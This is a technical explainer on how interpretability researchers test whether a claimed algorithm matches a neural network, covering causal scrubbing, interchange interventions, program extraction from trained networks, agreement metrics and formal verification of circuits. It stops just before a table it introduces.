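Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later said his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its percentage scores, when he did not really know what they meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored near 95% as basically correct. At 20% or 50%, he could not say whether an explanation was mostly right with small omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail, and using the score only as a guide while searching for explanations. Whether causal scrubbing is too strict a standard for language models is a separate dispute.

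A score near 100% would not prove the explanation correct either, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every sentence with a question mark in the test set also began with a capital letter, and no other sentence did, a detector of question marks and a detector of initial capitals would allow exactly the same swaps. If the correlation were strong but imperfect, mistaking one feature for the other would lower the score only slightly. The method also needs suitable inputs to swap. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a first name at three exact positions in a text and a surname at three others. A large collection of web text may contain only one such passage. For continuous quantities, the method requires exactly equal values, so it would not swap activations for 0.500 and 0.501.

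Redwood Research also gives two ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass. First, opposing components, such as those in the IOI circuit, can hide other omissions here, as they can in a faithfulness score. Second, scrubbing can reduce correlated noise. Suppose two irrelevant terms are each either +1 or −1 and always have the same sign. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If scrubbing draws the terms from different inputs, the variance falls to 2. If the noise was hurting the network, this reduction improves the score of a hypothesis that leaves out the correlation.

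Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add claims to the hypothesis, picking the ones that most change the scrubbed performance. If an added claim changes that performance a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. For a program that added four digits from left to right, they tried hypotheses with all 24 orders of the digits, and the scrubbed loss generally rose as the order became more wrong. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, which is correct because a + b and b + a are the same step.

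They also found a false hypothesis that scored 100%. The inputs were lists of digits ending in either +1 or −1, and the right answer was the sum of the whole list. The program always answered 2 too high. According to the false hypothesis, it ignored the last entry, so scrubbing could replace that entry at random:

| True last entry | Replacement | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
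| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2, even though scrubbing changed the program's answer half the time. The same kind of cancellation can give a poor circuit a perfect faithfulness score. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would have exposed the mistake. They expect the problem mainly in networks that perform poorly, because a network with no errors cannot offset getting worse on some inputs by improving on others.

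Some hypotheses pass because they are too vague. The hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list, for example, will pass whichever sorting method that part uses. To test for a particular method, the researcher has to include its intermediate steps in the hypothesis and assign them to components.

### Which swaps each method allows

In an interchange intervention, the second input can be anything, including one that should change the answer. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's. Causal scrubbing allows only swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. The experimenter uses the algorithm to choose these swaps, then compares the network's average loss before and after them, without ever comparing the network's output with the algorithm's.

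Suppose someone claims that L1, L2 and L3 in the adding network each hold all three input numbers, and that the output unit takes the first number from L1, the second from L2 and the third from L3. Causal scrubbing could replace an activation only with one from an input with the same three numbers, that is, the same input, so this false hypothesis would score 100%. An interchange intervention would refute it. If L3's activation during a run on [1, 3, 5] is replaced with the one from [4, 5, 6], the hypothesis predicts 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, but the network outputs 14.

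Causal scrubbing is also stricter in that it treats every path through the network separately. Suppose an early component feeds two later ones. An ordinary interchange intervention gives the early component one new activation, which both later components receive. Causal scrubbing can send each later component the early component's activation from a different input. This is more likely to cause a visible failure if the explanation wrongly treats the two paths as independent. It also takes more computing time, because there can be a great many paths.

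The two methods also treat errors differently. IIA counts each swap as a success or a failure, so a lucky result on one input can't make up for an error on another. Causal scrubbing averages over inputs first, which lets researchers try to explain why a network's loss is low without accounting for every random fluctuation in its outputs. Neither method checks intermediate values directly, so an algorithm can pass both tests even if it includes a step that never affects its output and corresponds to nothing in the network.

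Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, conclude that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

In the adding network, each variable had its own unit. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations. They replace some of the resulting numbers with the corresponding numbers from another input, then apply the inverse of φ to get activations again. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to find their directions, trains a rotation to serve as φ. Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

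Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
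4. The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly on all interchange interventions, including those that swap several variables at once. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are realistic but admit that the second and third can fail in some settings.

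The adding network roughly shows why the theorem holds. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so φ can work like a lookup table that recodes each activation in any way the researcher likes. It might recode the activation for [1, 3, 5] as the pair (1, 8), the first number and the sum of the other two. Replacing the 8 with the 11 from [4, 5, 6] gives (1, 11). By the third assumption, some setting of the activations makes the network output 12, and the inverse of φ can send (1, 11) to that setting. Another lookup table could recode the same activation as (4, 5), the sum of the first two numbers and the third. Both accounts of how the network adds would then have an IIA of 100%, because the lookup tables would supply the partial sums that the researcher attributes to the network.

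To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as φ and applied them to Pythia language models on the IOI task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task. But with a sufficiently complex φ, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in all four models before training, when their weights were still random. The untrained models could not do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can. Random weights change how the information in a sentence is represented but don't necessarily destroy it, so φ can learn to recover the information and do the computation that the model does not.

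Something similar happened in a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which suggested where the network stored the results. With nonlinear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most complex map also reached an IIA above 80% in an untrained version of the network, where guessing would give about 50%.

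Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, but its IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. They suspect that their φ was not powerful enough. So a perfect map can exist in theory even if a training procedure can't find it.

Causal scrubbing needs no φ, but it has a related loophole. Researchers can redraw the network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, and the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* acknowledges that this includes a lookup table. The method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic, so researchers need a separate argument that the redrawn graph still describes the network's own steps.

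### Restricting the map, or testing it on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it makes causal abstraction useless. They define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and are willing to leave that class open in the minimal definition. An experimenter can learn from even a contrived map how to control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such map provides a good explanation.

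A hypothetical circuit for another version of the task with two pairs illustrates the difference. It has two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair match, and the other records the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. No variable records whether the second pair match, but this can be calculated from the other two. A map that performs this calculation makes the circuit fit the algorithm that checks both pairs and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation in their minimal sense, though they recognise the strong intuition that the circuit does not really work that way.

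They think intuitions like this one are about what makes an explanation good, and that a good explanation should predict behaviour not yet observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. For the same reason, a map that reflects how a network really works should keep working on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

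The results of Sutter and colleagues partly support this reply. IIA was low when they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. But their perfect scores also came from sentences that φ had not seen in training, so holding back some of the data is not enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the explanation, and neither paper offers a general rule for how much.

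The other option is to restrict φ in advance, usually to linear maps. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly, so a linear map is less likely to perform a calculation that the network does not. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while their most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

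But some networks store information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that remember a sequence by storing its symbols at different orders of magnitude. They knew of no pretrained large language model that nonlinearly stored a variable an algorithm needs. That favours linear maps for language models, although researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

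Linearity isn't a complete safeguard, either. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway involved a single direction, which is about as simple as a linear map can be. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit is no evidence that the trained network learned it.

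## How is a claimed algorithm reimplemented and compared with the network?

An equivalence test compares the network's answers with those of the claimed algorithm, which causal scrubbing never does. The test therefore needs a second version of the computation that can run by itself. This might be another network with weights set by hand, a formula that replaces part of the original network, or a program that software extracts from the trained weights. What a match shows depends on where the second version came from, how the researchers define a match, and which inputs they try.

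### Weights set by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons out of earlier ones that detect lines and edges. They then built an artificial version from scratch, using the same ideas to choose its weights.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and natural curve neurons by recording how strongly each responded to synthetic images of curves. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This supports their account of how the curve neurons work, because the artificial version contains only what the account says is needed.

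Synthetic curves are a narrow test, however. Olah and colleagues thought some unexpected kind of photograph might also activate the natural neurons, and this comparison would not reveal that. "Approximated" also has no exact meaning until someone decides how far apart two activations can be and still match.

### A formula in place of neurons

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds modulo 113. Both inputs are between 0 and 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. They claim that the network does this with waves:

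1. For several whole numbers k, it converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113.
2. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The rule for the cosine is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the different values of k. The total determines the logit of c.

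For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For 50 + 80, the right answer is 17. The wrong answer 18 gets 0.998 from the cosine with k = 1, almost as much as 17 does, but only −0.37 from the cosine with k = 35. Adding the cosines for several values of k gives the right answer a clearly higher total.

Most of the network's neurons closely followed simple formulas made of sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of more than 80% of the neurons with the values that the formulas predicted, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The loss rose by only about 3% and the accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that vary as cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by about three quarters.

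*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes these checks as ablation experiments, but they are stricter than an ordinary ablation because the replacement values must depend on the input in the way the explanation predicts.

The fall in loss is good evidence that these waves carry the answer. It also shows that the modified network is not equivalent to the original, since it gives the right answers a higher probability. The formula leaves out the rest of the neurons' activity, which was making the original network slightly worse. Checking only whether performance survives would count the change as a success, so the outputs must be compared to detect the difference.

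### A program extracted from a recurrent network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the work of writing the second version. Their method, MIPS, turns a recurrent neural network into a Python program. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

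Here xᵢ is the new item, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output. Training determines the functions f and g.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task with 100% accuracy on test data, then simplifies its weights. On tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states tend to form tight clusters. For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. In other cases, clusters represent integers. For example, clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5.

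MIPS then tabulates the next state and the output for each combination of state and input, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. In binary addition, for example, the new carry is 1 whenever at least two of the three bits being added (the two input bits and the old carry) are 1. MIPS inserts the formulas into a Python loop that reads the list.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program performed it with 100% accuracy, and they had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. The program and the network therefore agree wherever both are right. But this does not show whether they agree on inputs where the network would fail, such as lists much longer than those in the tests.

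GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, solved 30 of the same tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. It wrote its programs from examples of inputs and outputs, without access to the networks, so its correct programs cannot be evidence of how the networks work, even though they are as accurate as those from MIPS. The evidence for the MIPS programs comes from the clusters, which connect each variable in the program to the network's hidden states.

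### A transformer rewritten as a program

Huang and colleagues extract programs from ordinary transformers. A tool called Tracr does the reverse by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* A trained network has no original program to compare against, so researchers need another way to check the program they extract.

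Huang and colleagues use a version of RASP called D-RASP. A program starts with two variables at every position, the token and its place in the sequence. It has four main kinds of line:

- **select** scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one.
- **aggregate** uses these scores to average a variable over positions.
- **element-wise** lines apply a function at each position separately, as blocks of neurons do.
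- **project** turns a variable into logits.

They prove that they can translate a GPT-2-type transformer into a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. The proof depends on the residual stream being a sum. At the start, the stream at each position is t + p, a token term plus a position term. An attention score multiplies something computed from one position's stream by something computed from another's, so it expands like (t + p)(t′ + p′) into four products. The program has a separate select line for each product. Later layers expand the same way, with more terms.

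For the proof, Huang and colleagues must assume that layer normalisation can divide by a constant. Before each half of a layer, a transformer normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the input, so dividing by it would stop the sum from separating into independent terms. For (3, 1), the standard deviation is 1 and normalisation gives (1, −1). For (6, 2), the standard deviation is 2 and the result is (1, −1) again, but dividing by a constant 1 would give (2, −2). The assumption is therefore safe only if the standard deviation hardly varies or the later layers are insensitive to the difference. Huang and colleagues train the constants to keep the network's outputs close to the original, then check how often the altered network still agrees with the original.

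The translated program can be too long to read. For a task that asks for the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616. In each layer, each of the four heads adds an averaged copy of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also split each block of neurons into a separate function for every variable, which doubles the number again. The two starting variables therefore become 2,000 by the last layer, where each head has a select line for every pair of them, or 16 million lines across the four heads. The splitting is an approximation rather than part of the exact translation, so they have to check that it preserves the outputs.

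They shorten the program with optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method of replacing an activation with the least harmful constant. Each connection has a gate, and closing it substitutes the constant. Training leaves as few gates open as possible while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network's outputs low. To avoid writing out the full program, they first remove whole connections between components, then paths through the remaining connections, and finally individual `select` lines. Where they can, they replace the learned matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the preceding position".

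Huang and colleagues use ablation to find the program, then check it by measuring the share of inputs on which it matches the network, which they call match accuracy. An input matches only if the program and the network have the same top prediction at every position that counted during training. In a copying task, for example, they must agree on every token of the copy and on the marker that ends it. An extraction succeeds if match accuracy is at least 90%.

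### Where the extraction worked and where it failed

For the task of finding the most frequent character, both programs shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the tokens over all positions, so "abac" gives 0.5 for "a" and 0.25 each for "b" and "c". The second turns these shares into logits, and the third applies the softmax function.

For copying a string without repeated tokens, the method automatically found the induction circuit's algorithm. For sorting, the program attends most to the smallest number larger than the current one.

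Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared them with programs extracted from them on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they found a network that still performed well on the longest inputs and extracted a program from it. On the other three (copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition), no network performed well on the longest inputs, and the extraction failed.

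The results were more mixed for 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. Each network had to predict which symbols could come next at each position. Fourteen networks handled long inputs, and the method extracted programs from nine of them but from none of the other three. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3, because the change to layer normalisation impaired that network. One of the nine successes was trivial because the language contains only strings of 1s, so the same symbols are always allowed, and pruning left no computation.

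To see how much the result depends on the starting weights, they trained ten networks for each of the eight successful tasks. The table shows how many different pruned circuits and final programs they found among the networks from which they could extract a program.

| Task | Coped with long inputs | Program extracted | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
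| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More common bit, three strings at once | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the task of finding the most frequent character, seven different circuits all reduced to the same program. Comparing their heads and connections would have made these networks look different, although they run the same algorithm in different places. The table also shows that networks from which a program could be extracted tended to handle long inputs, but there were exceptions. Two networks in the last row yielded a program but did not handle long inputs, while three that copied strings with unique pairs handled long inputs but did not yield a program.

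Huang and colleagues attribute the extraction failures to the networks, arguing that a network that performs poorly on longer inputs probably relies on messy shortcuts and is unlikely to contain a short program. They tested this on six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required agreement only on short inputs, they could extract programs from three. In the other three, linearising layer normalisation still reduced agreement to nearly zero, which fits the idea that these networks work in complicated ways. However, Huang and colleagues accept that the method could miss a short program that does exist, for example because the network needs true layer normalisation.

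The extracted programs don't explain all of the networks' behavior. Their match accuracy averaged 95%, so on about one input in twenty, a program's output differed from its network's in at least one token. Most of these networks are nearly perfect at their tasks, so a textbook program for the same task would also pass the 90% threshold. Agreement therefore supports the extracted program as an explanation mainly because its lines come from the network's weights.

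### What counts as a match?

A researcher can compare the program's top answers with the network's or compare their full probability distributions, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the network gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A program that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and the program's is 1.57. If the program instead gives 0.49 and 0.51, its top answer is different but the divergence is only 0.0008. Comparing top answers is the natural choice if the claim is about what the network will do. Comparing probabilities is better if the claim is about how likely the network makes each answer, but this isn't possible with a program that outputs only an answer.

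For longer outputs, researchers also have to choose whether to score single tokens or whole sequences. If a program matches the network on 99% of tokens and the mismatches are independent, it matches only about 60% of 50-token sequences completely. To match 90% of the sequences, it would have to match 99.8% of the tokens. The 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues use therefore requires higher per-token accuracy for long answers than for one-token answers.

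*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) measured this gap in Transformer Programs, which are transformers whose restricted design lets researchers convert the trained network directly into Python code. The table compares the share of correct tokens with the share of completely correct answers.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one type of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
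| Addition with hints about digit positions | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These figures measure accuracy (how often the answer is right), not agreement. A network and a program that are each right on 97% of inputs agree on every input if they make identical mistakes, but on only 94% if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two behave in the same way.

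A large gap in accuracy rules out close agreement. Lee and colleagues give an example from the training of an addition network. Transformer Programs begin training with mixtures of options, such as an attention head that reads a weighted average of several variables, and training gradually narrows each mixture to one option. At an intermediate stage, the network got every digit right on 90.50% of problems. Extracting a program replaced every mixture with a single option, and the program got every digit right on only 14.16%. Even if it had copied all of the network's mistakes, the two could have agreed on no more than about 24% of problems, so the program did not describe the network, although its code was readable.

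Researchers should fix the agreement threshold in advance, just as they should fix the margin for a negligible ablation effect. Huang and colleagues say they chose their 90% threshold by common sense. Researchers should also consider what a trivial program would score. If a network answers "no" to 90% of inputs, a program that always answers "no" agrees with it on 90% of them.

Tolerances can also add up over several steps. Huang and colleagues accept a simpler matrix in the last stage of their method if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. A program that started at 92% could therefore fall to about 87%, below the original threshold. In practice, average match accuracy did not fall at this stage.

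### What a random sample can show

Suppose a researcher runs a program and a network on 80,000 random inputs and finds no mismatch. This doesn't prove that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% can be rejected at 95% confidence, which leaves

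p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 80,000, the limit is 0.0000374, or about one input in 26,700. A quick approximation is 3/n.

The same formula shows why failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence. After 20 inputs without a mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 13.9%. Claiming at least 99% agreement requires 299 inputs without a mismatch. The calculation also assumes that the program was final before the test. If the researcher finds a mismatch, corrects the program and runs the same inputs again, a perfect score no longer supports the limit on the mismatch rate.

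The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the inputs. For example, if the inputs are random sequences of seven symbols, each drawn from a set of six, one sequence in 279,936 consists of seven copies of the symbol 4. If the program and the network disagree only on that sequence, a test on 80,000 random inputs has a 75% chance of missing it. The conclusion that mismatches are rarer than one in 26,700 would still be correct for random inputs, but it would not help someone whose inputs often consist of one repeated symbol.

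### Checking every input

If the number of possible inputs is small, researchers can test all of them instead of a sample. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 113² = 12,769 inputs. Studies of this task usually train on some of the pairs and test on the others. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used about 3,830 for training and 8,939 for testing. An equivalence test should include both groups, because an explanation of the network also has to cover the inputs it was trained on.

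Checking every input also gives an exact mismatch rate, so no confidence level is needed. If 12,769 inputs make up the whole set and none produces a mismatch, the rate is zero, whereas if they were a random sample from a much larger set, the true rate could still be 0.023%. When there are mismatches, the researcher has a complete list in which to look for a pattern.

Lee and colleagues found an input that broke a program with a perfect score on its random test set. The program's task was to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. They used a solver, which converts the program and the task into logical constraints and searches for an input that makes the program fail. It found a list of seven 4s, for which the program answered 6 at every position instead of 7.

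Reading the code showed that the program counted the seven 4s correctly but could not answer 7. Its labels stopped at 6 because no training example had needed the answer 7. The input list was within the range of symbols and lengths allowed in training, but the random test had not included it.

They also ran another program of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 lists (0.0125%), all of which contained a value that occurred six or seven times. A random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. The missing label cannot explain every failure, since the answer 6 was available. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks answered all 335,922 lists correctly.

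Lee and colleagues checked programs against the task, not against a separate network, but the same method can test equivalence by running the network and the program on every input and listing the disagreements. The number of inputs grows very quickly with list length. Allowing lists of up to ten values instead of seven would raise the total from about 336,000 to more than 72 million. Solvers also slow down sharply as inputs get longer. On a related task, Lee and colleagues' solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish within eight hours for length eight, so they ran every input of that length instead. For some networks, compact proofs give a bound over all inputs with less computation.

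A program can also be correct in every detail and still explain little. The programs for ranking values by frequency had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace particular mistakes through the code. In one case, the program counted a value correctly, but the learned weights applied to that count favoured a wrong answer. They could not, however, recover the full ranking algorithm from the code.

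### Checking a continuous region

Running every input is impossible when the inputs are images, because the brightness of each pixel can vary continuously. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once. They apply it to circuits, not to separate programs. If G is the network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and Z is a region of inputs around chosen images, they require

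‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The condition limits the largest difference in the region, not the average.

A made-up network with one input shows how verification differs from sampling. Let G(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 0.1·max(0, x − 1), and let the circuit keep only the first term. With δ = 0.02, the circuit passes at x = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, where the differences are 0, 0 and 0.01, but it fails at x = 1.5, where the difference is 0.05. A verifier checks a whole range of inputs. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the missing term can be as large as 0.05, so the verifier cannot certify the circuit. It can certify the circuit for x between 0.5 and 1.2, where the missing term is at most 0.02.

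To apply this to real networks, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They start with the full network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passes. In one version, the circuit passes if the difference stays within the tolerance on sampled inputs, while the other requires the verifier to prove this for the whole region. The table shows results for 100 circuits per dataset, with size measured in neurons for MNIST and in image filters for the others.

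| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second. Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the tested images but exceeded the tolerance on some nearby input. The verified circuits were only slightly larger and, by construction, always stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

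Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to stay within the tolerance for every set of activations that the excluded components produce as the input varies over a region, instead of testing it with those components set to zero or to their averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation met this standard, depending on the dataset and the method.

These guarantees are strong, but they cover only small changes to particular images, so a circuit that passes may still fail on a different photograph of the same object. Current verifiers are also too slow for the largest models, and Hadad and colleagues worked with small vision networks from a verification competition.

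## Can a program match every output without being the network's mechanism?

It can, even when a researcher checks every possible input. Exclusive-or takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both of these formulas compute it:

f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab

g(a, b) = |a − b|

They agree on all four inputs, but the first computes the product ab and the second has no corresponding step.

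Suppose a network computes f and a researcher believes it computes g. The researcher ablates the inputs and compares the results with what g predicts:

| Change | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| a set to 0 | b | b |
| a set to its mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a and b both set to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ablating a alone can't reveal the mistake. While b keeps its normal value, both formulas give a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1, for any a between 0 and 1. Zero ablation, mean ablation and replacing a with its value from another input therefore all support the wrong formula, and the same is true of ablating b alone. Setting both inputs to 0.5 reveals the mistake.

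The researcher could also look inside the network for a component that holds the product ab, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the researcher sets this component to 0 on the input (1, 1), f predicts an output of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The other formula makes no prediction because it has no such component.

### Where agreement is informative

Any correct program agrees with a perfectly accurate network on every input, whatever steps the program uses. So high agreement with an accurate network is mostly evidence that the program can do the task.

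Agreement on the network's errors is more informative than overall agreement, so it is worth reporting separately. Suppose a network makes 24 errors on 10,000 inputs. A program that is always right agrees with it on 9,976 of them. A second program that makes 20 of the same errors, and no others, agrees on 9,996. The two scores, 99.76% and 99.96%, look almost the same, but the second program reproduces 83% of the network's errors and the first reproduces none.

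A researcher can also compare all the logits, since two programs with the same top answer may predict different scores for the other answers. Unusual inputs help if the network gets some of them wrong, because a program that always gives the correct answer will not match the network on those inputs. If the network makes no errors on any input, as with exclusive-or, the researcher can compare only the logits and the internal values.

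### Four conditions on every step

Palumbo and colleagues turn the comparison of internal values into a formal test. They divide the network t into successive components and the program h into the same number of steps. Abstraction maps, α, translate activations into the program's symbols, and concretization maps, γ, translate symbols into activations that the rest of the network can use.

Write zᵢ for the network's activations after component i, and sᵢ for the value the program holds after step i when it runs by itself. The program's step i is hᵢ, and Rᵢ is everything in the network after component i. The four conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms, are:

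| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(zᵢ) = sᵢ | The program, run from the start, holds the same value as the network |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(zᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)) | Given the network's own previous value, one step of the program produces the network's next value |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = t(x) | The network's answer stays the same when the program replaces its first i components |
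| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x) | The network's answer stays the same when the program replaces component i alone |

Each condition must hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from the chosen distribution. The two equivalence axioms measure internal agreement, though at the last step prefix equivalence is the same as output agreement. The two replaceability axioms use interventions to check whether the network can use the values that the program supplies.

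Testing the steps separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the program could still be wrong on 20%. Palumbo and colleagues showed this by replacing 1% of the items produced by the first step of one of their programs with random ones. This left the component test results for the later steps unchanged, but it changed the prefix test results and raised the limit on the share of wrong final answers from 1.28% to 3.15%.

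### A network that solves logic puzzles

They applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q" and "q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 assignments to try. The network was right on 99.76% of test problems.

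According to their explanation, the first layer reads the tokens and stores each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons respond to particular assignments. For example, one neuron activates if making only the first variable true satisfies every clause. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active enough, so it solves the problem by trying every assignment.

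The first step matched the network on all 80,000 test problems, provided that "p or q" and "q or p" counted as the same clause. When the order had to match too, ε was 0.849. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it makes no logical difference, but a perfect score can depend heavily on what the researcher treats as equal. Replacing the first layer's output with a standard vector for each clause was less successful than reading the clauses from it. The replacement gave an ε of 0.042, meaning that the network changed its answer on about 4% of problems, so the real activations contain something that the list of clauses leaves out.

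For the neurons, Palumbo and colleagues tried two versions of the second step. In the simpler one, each neuron has a short list of assignments and becomes active if any of them works. The other uses small decision trees, which can also make a neuron inactive when certain other assignments work. The table gives the upper 95% confidence limit on ε for each version.

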